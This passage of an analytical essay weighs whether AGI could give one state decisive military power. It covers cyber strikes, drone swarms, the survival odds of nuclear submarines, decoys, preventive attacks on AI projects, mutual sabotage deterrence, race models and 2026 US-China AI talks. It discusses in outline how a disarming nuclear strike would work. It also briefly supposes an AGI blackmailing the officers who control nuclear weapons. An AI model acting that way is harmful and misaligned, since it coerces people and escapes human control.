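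Better designs help little if they are too expensive to build in quantity. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI will remove this limit because much of the price of aerospace equipment pays for office work. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

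Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, support a saving smaller than tenfold. Research takes 28–48% of their spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on making and launching rockets by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that component prices also include engineering labour, and that defence suppliers have extra paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances. That could close some of the gap, but a tenfold saving without better robots looks like the optimistic end of the range.

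The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is the work that has to happen outside a computer. Pimpale points to discoveries that OpenAI's models have made in mathematics and physics, but a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while engineers have to build a new torpedo and test it in the water. Fearon adds that turning a good idea for a drone swarm into a military capability takes thousands of small decisions about factories, training and procedures, made by people who disagree and have different information. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut", meaning that a military can't benefit from advances it is unable to absorb.

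Faster research could also help states that are behind. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough can rediscover. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers later discovered it independently. A rival with slightly weaker AI might likewise rediscover the leader's designs without stealing anything.

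### Cyber attack and defence

The clearest example of a wonder weapon in Mitre's testimony is a "splendid first cyber strike". AGI would find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, write programs to exploit them and launch all the programs at once, so that the enemy could not hit back by the same means. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Software suits AI well because an AI can test an attack thousands of times on a copy of the target before using it. Anthropic's Mythos model has already found vulnerabilities by itself.

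Even a perfect cyber strike of this kind would leave the enemy's missiles in place. To stop nuclear retaliation, the attacker would have to break into the systems that carry launch orders, or into the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons are not networked, and that the technology needed to deliver them would have been familiar in the 1950s. States can also "air-gap" a system by keeping it physically disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even AGI has no reliable way to cross such a gap. The weak point is communication, since a submarine at sea has to receive its orders by radio. Fearon thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect those messages, though he admits he is partly guessing.

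The effects of a cyber attack also tend to be temporary. Engineers restore the network or replace the damaged machines, so the attacker has to follow up quickly with bombs, troops or a change of government. Weisiger notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable Ukrainian society. AGI could be much better than the human hackers in this example, but the case shows that an attacker must break many systems to paralyse a country.

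AI may in time help cyber defenders more than attackers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines the contest between the two. At present an attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect every line. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit. But an enemy who took over the AI that guards a network would control the whole network, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* notes in its account of the report. The danger is greatest during the transition, when one side has AI that finds flaws and the other still runs old software.

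Fearon describes another effect that might discourage war. When both sides are good at breaking into military systems, neither can be sure that its own systems will work when needed. This makes complex operations riskier to start, especially a disarming nuclear strike, which is among the most complex.

### Mass-produced autonomous forces

AI could also replace the crews of aircraft, ships and vehicles. A robot aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. The same software can fly one aircraft or a million, so a state with AGI could build forces far larger than its number of trained pilots would allow.

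RAND's researchers tested the value of numbers with the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. When every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. In RAND's example, one side has 300 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheap ones.

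- Strength of the better aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Strength of the cheaper aircraft: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The cheaper force wins, with about 300 aircraft left. A ninefold advantage in quality is worth only a threefold advantage in numbers, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. RAND based the figure of nine on the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and treats it as roughly the best anyone could hope for against a capable enemy.

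In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more, but the economics have changed since 1945. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 300 superior aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the 950 cheap ones would cost about a third less in total.

This is good evidence that AI could favour larger forces, but weaker evidence that it would favour the first state to reach AGI. Cheap drones need adequate software and very large factories, so the advantage may go to the country that manufactures the most. The square law also assumes that all 950 aircraft reach the battle, but they would need bases, fuel and working radio links. Weisiger expects enemies to use jamming and simple nets against drones, as both armies have in Ukraine. In a war between equals, so many machines would be lost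 that the rate of resupply would limit even an AGI-directed force.

Fearon also guesses that robots will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and more firepower. Azerbaijan used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, while Ukraine used them to slow Russia down. In both cases, drones helped a state gain or hold limited territory, which is far from dominance over every rival.

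### Better decisions in command

AGI might also beat an enemy by planning further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe a "trap" as a move that looks attractive but turns out badly only after a certain number of further moves. For example, a commander might shift supplies to support a promising advance and discover six decisions later that another front cannot hold. A planner who can reliably see eight decisions ahead can set that trap for an opponent who can see only five. The advantage could therefore appear suddenly, once the better planner could see far enough ahead to set the trap.

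*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) makes the most extreme claim about command. It predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps humans involved in the decisions will lose.

The weakness in both arguments is that neither side in a war has complete information. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random wins a third of the time, however intelligent the opponent is. Generals can randomise too, and Weisiger thinks competition already forces them to be unpredictable. His example is the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940. If the French and British had understood it sooner and moved their forces, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. AGI might have recognised the plan as the best gamble available, but the plan would still have been risky.

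RAND's researchers expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and local units choose how to achieve it. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. Smarter AI at either level does not supply the missing facts, particularly when the enemy jams the radio.

Speed is harder to dismiss as a source of decisive advantage, because a force that reacts in seconds may defeat one that takes minutes, even if its decisions are no wiser. But Weisiger points out that armed forces could get much of that speed from AI well short of AGI, so a rival that lost the race to AGI might have most of it too. He also warns that a new military AGI would probably have blind spots, as current AI does, and that a motivated enemy would look for them.

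### Economic growth turned into power

The slowest route to dominance, through economic growth, may be the most plausible. As AGI does more of a country's work, the economy grows faster, and the government spends part of the extra wealth on computers, factories and weapons. RAND calls the point at which such a lead sustains itself "decisive economic advantage". It arises when better AI is used more widely and the revenue funds further improvements, so that followers fall further behind each year.

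Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which worldwide productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs at most 2,500 times the computation used to train the largest models so far. If only one of two equal economies grew at that rate and the other grew at 3% a year, the first would be nearly twice as large as the second after three years and more than seven times as large after ten. A sevenfold economic advantage would transform the military balance, but the rival would have years to see it coming, copy the technology or build more nuclear weapons.

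The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the United States and China, which lead in frontier models, will not necessarily gain the most from AI. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically turn into power, and says it would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. A lead may last longer if computing power turns out to be the deciding resource. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. They leave the question open, but note that the developers who spent the most on computing have so far reached important thresholds first, with many others not far behind.

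Wealth also gives a state less military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent than it once did. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's and 2% the size of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has not persuaded it to give them up, despite having a far larger arsenal and economy. On this view, a state's economy could grow sevenfold and the state could still be unable to conquer a poor neighbour that had a few hidden nuclear missiles.

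### Could AI find and destroy a nuclear arsenal?

All the mechanisms so far are limited by the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the case for a decisive advantage depends on whether AGI could remove that ability. Before the current interest in AGI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that computers were eroding both of the ways states protect their nuclear forces. Accurate missiles make it easier to destroy hardened silos, and better sensors make it easier to find mobile launchers and submarines. They also found that accuracy reduces the need for large warheads, because a low-yield weapon that lands within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with little or no fallout.

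Pimpale builds on their work and gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible. He lists six things an attacker must achieve together. The defender's options in the table come mainly from Fearon and from Goldstein and Salib.

| The attacker must | How AI might help | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the enemy from launching when it detects an attack | Confuse warning systems, and strike from submarines that can hit targets 2,000 km away in ten minutes | Let more people order a launch, or automate it |
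| Destroy submarines | Search with radar and laser satellites, then follow with underwater drones | Use decoys, or hide submarines in large lakes |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Track them with the same radar satellites | Build more launchers and decoys |
| Destroy silos | Build cheaper and more accurate missiles | Build more silos |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Put tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit | Use missiles that change course, undersea drones or smuggled bombs |
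| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Use low-yield weapons that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions | No technical answer |

Pimpale thinks these tasks have protected deterrence because they are expensive rather than physically impossible. He measures this with a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender will go bankrupt first. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

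The submarines are the hardest to find. Pimpale cites research showing that a moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect. He says lasers at certain frequencies could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither method works all the time, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. Pruet and colleagues mention that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI can extract more from a faint signal, but only if the signal reaches the sensor, and Goldstein and Salib object that physics limits how far useful information, such as engine noise, travels through churning seawater.

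Much of Pimpale's case depends on the assumption that the attacker's costs fall while the defender's do not. For that to happen, the attacker needs a large and lasting lead in AI. If the rival steals the model or builds a similar one two years later, its missiles, decoys and submarines become cheaper too. The attacker would also need years to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and could hardly do so in secret.

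### The ten submarines

To see how good the attacker would have to be, suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it destroys all ten is *p*¹⁰, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
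| 90% | 65% | 1 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.01 |

An attacker that succeeds against a submarine nine times out of ten would be extraordinarily good by any navy's standards, but would still probably face retaliation. *p* is the probability that the attacker finds the submarine, is still following it when the order comes, and hits it with a weapon that works. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, *p* is only 91%.

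The number of submarines matters as much as their quality. Britain normally has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying any given submarine would have a 90% chance of leaving Britain with none at sea. Against a country with ten on patrol, the chance of destroying them all would be 35%, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. Better sensors would therefore threaten small nuclear powers well before large ones.

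The calculation assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', which is probably false. Suppose a new sensor has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine in the ocean and a 10% chance of exposing none, because the enemy has found a way to block it. Each submarine still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, and on average one still survives, but the chance of retaliation falls from 65% to 10%. A single breakthrough that works against the whole fleet is therefore much more dangerous to the defender than a series of separate improvements. The attacker, however, faces a 10% chance that all ten submarines survive, compared with one in ten billion if the attacks were independent.

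Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If its satellite network or command software has a 5% chance of breaking down during the attack, the attacker can never be more than 95% sure of success, however accurate its weapons are. With *p* at 99%, the chance that at least one submarine survives rises from 10% to 14%. The defender's communications can also fail, and ten surviving submarines that never receive an order to fire may not retaliate at all.

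Missile defence can partly compensate for a failure to destroy every submarine. Suppose each submarine carries 100 warheads and the attacker's defences stop each warhead independently 95% of the time. If one submarine survives, at least one of its warheads will almost certainly get through. With defences that stop 99%, the chance is still 63%. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would face about a 6% chance of losing at least one city, before counting silos, mobile launchers and bombers. Whether that risk is acceptable is a political judgement.

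None of these numbers describes a real navy. The calculation can establish thresholds, such as that 90% is nowhere near enough against ten independent targets, and show which assumptions matter most. It cannot establish whether *p* is 5% or 95% today, or what AGI would make it. The attacker would also have trouble finding out. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. A navy can practise following foreign submarines in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse sinking them all within a few minutes. Fearon considers this one of the main reasons that no leader could trust an AGI's estimate of success. AGI could run better simulations, but nobody would have real attacks to compare them with.

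### AI for hiding

Most arguments that AI could make a disarming strike possible assume that the side searching for the other's weapons is the one using AI. Around 2000 the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal pointed out that two decades of better computers had not brought this about, and suggested that deception might be AI's best military use.

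RAND's researchers have since described "fog of war machines", programs that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, move real units when no satellite was overhead, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs. AI could plan deceptions continuously and for every unit.

Decoys make it much harder to destroy all of a state's mobile missile launchers. Suppose a state hides ten launchers among ninety decoys that look identical to the attacker's sensors. An attacker with enough weapons for half of the hundred targets would hit all ten launchers about once in 1,700 attempts. To hit all ten reliably, the attacker needs either sensors that can distinguish launchers from decoys or twice as many weapons, and the defender can respond by building more decoys.

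Geist and RAND's researchers go further and argue that the problem is mathematically hard. An attacker has to combine data from many sensors into one picture, a task that computer scientists class as NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem both quickly and exactly, and most experts believe that none exists. This doesn't guarantee that a defender's forces will stay hidden, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and computers often solve ordinary cases well enough. But a defender with good decoys can try to create the worst cases deliberately, and an attacker that must find every submarine can't settle for an approximate solution.

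A threatened state has other options if hiding becomes difficult. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Qinghai Lake, where foreign submarine-hunters could not follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel beneath any missile shield. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities in advance. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and a former White House official also emphasised physics and countermeasures in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. They accept that AI could improve targeting, but think secure second-strike forces would prevent even a state with a large lead in AGI from fully imposing its will.

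Some of these remedies could preserve a state's deterrent against AGI but would make an accidental catastrophe more likely. Goldstein and Salib describe "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. They also imagine a weak state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

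The evidence favours Fearon over Pimpale for large nuclear powers that have time to react, because the attacker has to solve every part of the problem at once, while the defender needs only one method that works. The balance is much closer for a small arsenal, or for a state that does not notice a rival's breakthrough before the rival has built the equipment. Fearon is confident only about "well-postured" forces, and military planners have sometimes been slow to fix known weaknesses.

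An AGI could also target the people who control nuclear weapons. Fearon admits that he has no answer to one that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of the weapons or the leaders who command them. He considers such mind control fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to produce suspicion and division instead of obedience. Ordinary blackmail of a few officers seems less fanciful, and it would bypass air gaps and decoys.

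### What a leading state could gain without disarming its rivals

A state with AGI could gain a great deal even if its rivals kept their nuclear weapons. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to exploit such cases. It could win one proxy war after another while avoiding any attack on a nuclear power's own territory. They think that if China had AGI and the United States did not, the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the South China Sea.

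Fearon explains the limits of conventional superiority by comparing wrestling with an auction. A conventional war is like wrestling, because the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. AGI would make a state stronger in conventional war without making it care more about the outcome. Beijing and Washington both care intensely about Taiwan, so conventional superiority might tempt one of them to act but still not settle the dispute.

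A state that won on the battlefield would also have to govern the country it defeated. Weisiger points out that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that AGI could write propaganda good enough to make people act against their basic interests. He thinks people would probably resist harder if they suspected that every message in the conqueror's favour came from a machine.

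## Whether a race for AGI would provoke attack or hold steady

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme has to act on its beliefs about what AGI would do, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if AGI could never make a disarming nuclear strike possible, leaders who feared that a rival would soon be capable of one might attack first. Fearon's arguments about decoys and hidden submarines would therefore prevent such an attack only if those leaders believed them.

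### When a state might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples of people who contemplated a preventive attack in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's bomb programme. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The best-known preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, in Iraq, Syria and Iran, hit states that had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both have them.

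A simple inequality shows what such a decision depends on. A state attacks if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *q* is the chance that the rival's lead would otherwise become decisive, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The table sets *L* at 100. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| What leaders believe | *p* | *q* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *C* | Result |
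|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably not be decisive | 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 20 | No attack |
| AGI could well be decisive | 50% | 50% | 25 | 20 | Attack |
| The same, but the rival has probably hidden copies of its model | 20% | 50% | 10 | 20 | No attack |
| AGI could well be decisive, but nuclear war is more likely | 50% | 50% | 25 | 50 | No attack |
| AGI will almost certainly be decisive, and the attack will almost certainly work | 90% | 90% | 81 | 50 | Attack |

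The first and second rows differ only in what the leaders believe AGI means, not in anything the rival has done. With *p* at 50% and *C* at 20, the leaders attack once they put *q* above 40%, and well-informed people's estimates of *q* differ by far more than 40 percentage points.

Most of *C* is the risk of nuclear war, and how bad that would be compared with domination by the rival is a value judgement that intelligence agencies can't make for leaders. If leaders think the two would be equally bad, and ignore smaller costs, they should attack when *p* × *q* is greater than the chance that attacking would start a nuclear war. If they think nuclear war would be ten times as bad, a 2.5% chance of it cancels the case for attack in the second row. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated domination as the worse outcome.

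The inequality leaves out time. An attack may delay the rival by only a few months, and a state could instead wait or steal the model. If it waits, it learns more about *q*, but *p* falls once the rival has copied its model elsewhere. Leaders inclined to attack therefore feel the most pressure to do so while their evidence is still poor. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, likewise treats the decision as dependent on leaders' expectations.

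Mueller describes three ways to avert such an attack. A state can harden or hide its facilities, which lowers *p*; threaten to retaliate, which raises *C*; or reassure its rival by being open or sharing the technology, which lowers *q* or *L*. He notes that threats work badly against sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China. The three expect rivals to disable the project of any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and say that it already describes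 the situation between the AI powers.

They set out an example of how attacks could escalate:

1. spying on developers' messages, phones and offices
2. covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

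The proposal assumes that states will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival whether or not the rival can control it, that they can find out what their rivals are building, and that their leaders will behave rationally. It also assumes that sabotage is much easier than protection, and the evidence for this is fairly good. No data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

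Because the threat works only while data centres are vulnerable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Mueller's first method is the opposite, to harden the data centres. Hardening makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a rival may take the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before it is finished.

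AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not rely mainly on retaliation. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas a state caught trying to build superintelligence may lose only a data centre, and can try again. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of keeping a project hidden might think it worth the risk. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questions whether the nuclear comparison holds.

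### Would anyone notice?

On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska became the first American aircraft to pick up traces of that year's Soviet nuclear test, collecting radioactive dust on a paper filter. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the discovery, the CIA still estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, almost four years too late. The government learned of the test only because a nuclear explosion leaves physical traces that spread across an ocean.

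AGI may leave no such trace. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, which is probably true of the largest, but a photograph of the roof doesn't show whether the computers inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, writes in the RAND collection that the important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect. She suggests watching computing power, energy use and published test results.

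Computing power is the best of these indicators. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance. Computing power is useful for telling a leading laboratory from a minor one, but much less so for telling whether one of two leading laboratories is six months ahead, because a better training method could account for the whole difference.

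Spies might do better. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But they would be reading the opinions of people who may not know how close they are to AGI. Even the AI Futures Project, which follows American companies closely, did not foresee the acceleration it now estimates at Anthropic.

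False alarms would be common even with excellent intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly close to AGI. An agency would raise the alarm 90% of the time if this were true and 5% of the time if it were false. When the alarm comes, the chance that it is correct is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 49%

Leaders who attacked on this warning would be wrong about half the time. If the chance at the outset were 1%, they would be wrong about 85% of the time. After a nuclear false alarm, a state with a secure second-strike force can wait to see whether anything explodes, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its only opportunity to act.

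### Red lines and escalation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, an essay that broadly accepts how Hendrycks and colleagues describe the rivalry, objects that red lines for AI development are unclear and that nobody can monitor them.

Hendrycks and colleagues identify "intelligence recursion" as an especially dangerous activity. They mean AI research that AI carries out entirely on its own, as distinct from research in which AI helps people. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but a company could cross the line without any visible event. The last human researchers might stop making the important decisions over several months, and a rival government would have to notice the change and agree on when it happened.

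Hendrycks and colleagues recommend preparing for covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so an attacker can avoid a diplomatic crisis. But the threat of sabotage can't deter a government that mistakes the attack for a software fault. Worse, a government whose training run fails by accident may conclude that a rival sabotaged it, and retaliate.

Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf with missiles this year, but during a war that had already begun. An attack on a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to explain its intended responses beforehand so that neither misreads the other. This would help only if the other side believed the explanation and believed that the attacker would stop.

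Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, they say, and the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests some measures. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage can demand inspections, which would reduce the need to guess. AI inspectors might check a facility and report only whether it was following the rules. Putting facilities in remote places would keep cities out of danger, and better cyber weapons would make missiles unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

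This is a good argument for agreeing on rules about sabotage before a crisis, but a weaker one for believing that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The inspections would have to reveal whether a state was building a dangerous model, and inspections that could do this could also be used to enforce an agreed limit on AI development. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because nobody can verify it. They would reply that a treaty also needs force behind it. That may be true, but their scheme still depends on verification as much as the treaties they dismiss.

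### A race in which nobody can attack

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, leaves out the possibility of attack to study how competition affects safety. In its model, each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. The AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

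Suppose everyone knows every team's skill, and the best team leads the second by *Δ*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected gain is at most *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore overtake if *s* exceeds *Δ*/*e*, and the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* at 0.5, it is 60%.

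If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over the possible skills gives these results when *e* is 1:

| Number of teams | Maximum skill *μ* | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

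In the model, more competitors make disaster more likely, while a wider range of skill makes it less likely because cutting corners has less effect on who wins. Information increases the danger in all three cases, since teams that know they are close have the most reason to neglect safety. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real probability of disaster. The assumptions include a single race for a single prize, and precautions that always slow a team down.

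Some evidence suggests that competition weakens safety precautions. In the RAND collection in September 2025, Miles Brundage pointed out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. He also found that companies now typically gave outside testers days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back models for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. His evidence is about companies competing for customers, and governments that feared for their survival might take larger risks. Hendrycks and colleagues think some officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By their account, Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

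In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to states and argue that the race becomes more dangerous as the case for racing gets stronger. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, a rival would have strong reasons to attack before the race was over. The winner might also lose control of its system, or a few people inside the winning state might use it to take power at home.

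"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, so verification can solve the problem. Which dilemma applies depends on how likely each state thinks it is to win, and how likely it thinks victory is to end in disaster. If victory is worth 100, and defeat or disaster nothing, a state that sees a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance that victory ends in disaster expects 35 from a race. It should prefer almost any reliable agreement. A state that puts those chances at 90% and 5% expects about 86, and may see little reason to stop.

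Kreps, in the RAND collection, takes the opposite position on speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or where they would draw the line. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten the period before AGI. AGI could then help leaders forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and governments could run such simulations with shared methods while keeping their own systems private.

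Kreps's argument and the race model lead to different conclusions about information because they address different dangers. Kreps worries that ignorance will cause a war, while Armstrong and his co-authors worry that knowing the race is close will cause an accident. Both could be right, in which case published test results might calm a defence ministry but also push engineers to skip a safety check.

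The weak point in Kreps's case is that speed and openness conflict. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. Neither government seems likely to trust a crisis simulation from the other's AI. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but if the November forecasts are right, the uncertain period may be short whatever governments do. That would test her claim about speed without the openness she thinks must go with it.

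### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments developed plans to cooperate on AI around the time of the September meeting. On 20 September, economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). At the White House four days later, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new limits, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports.

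The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the incident channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI, although the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

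Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

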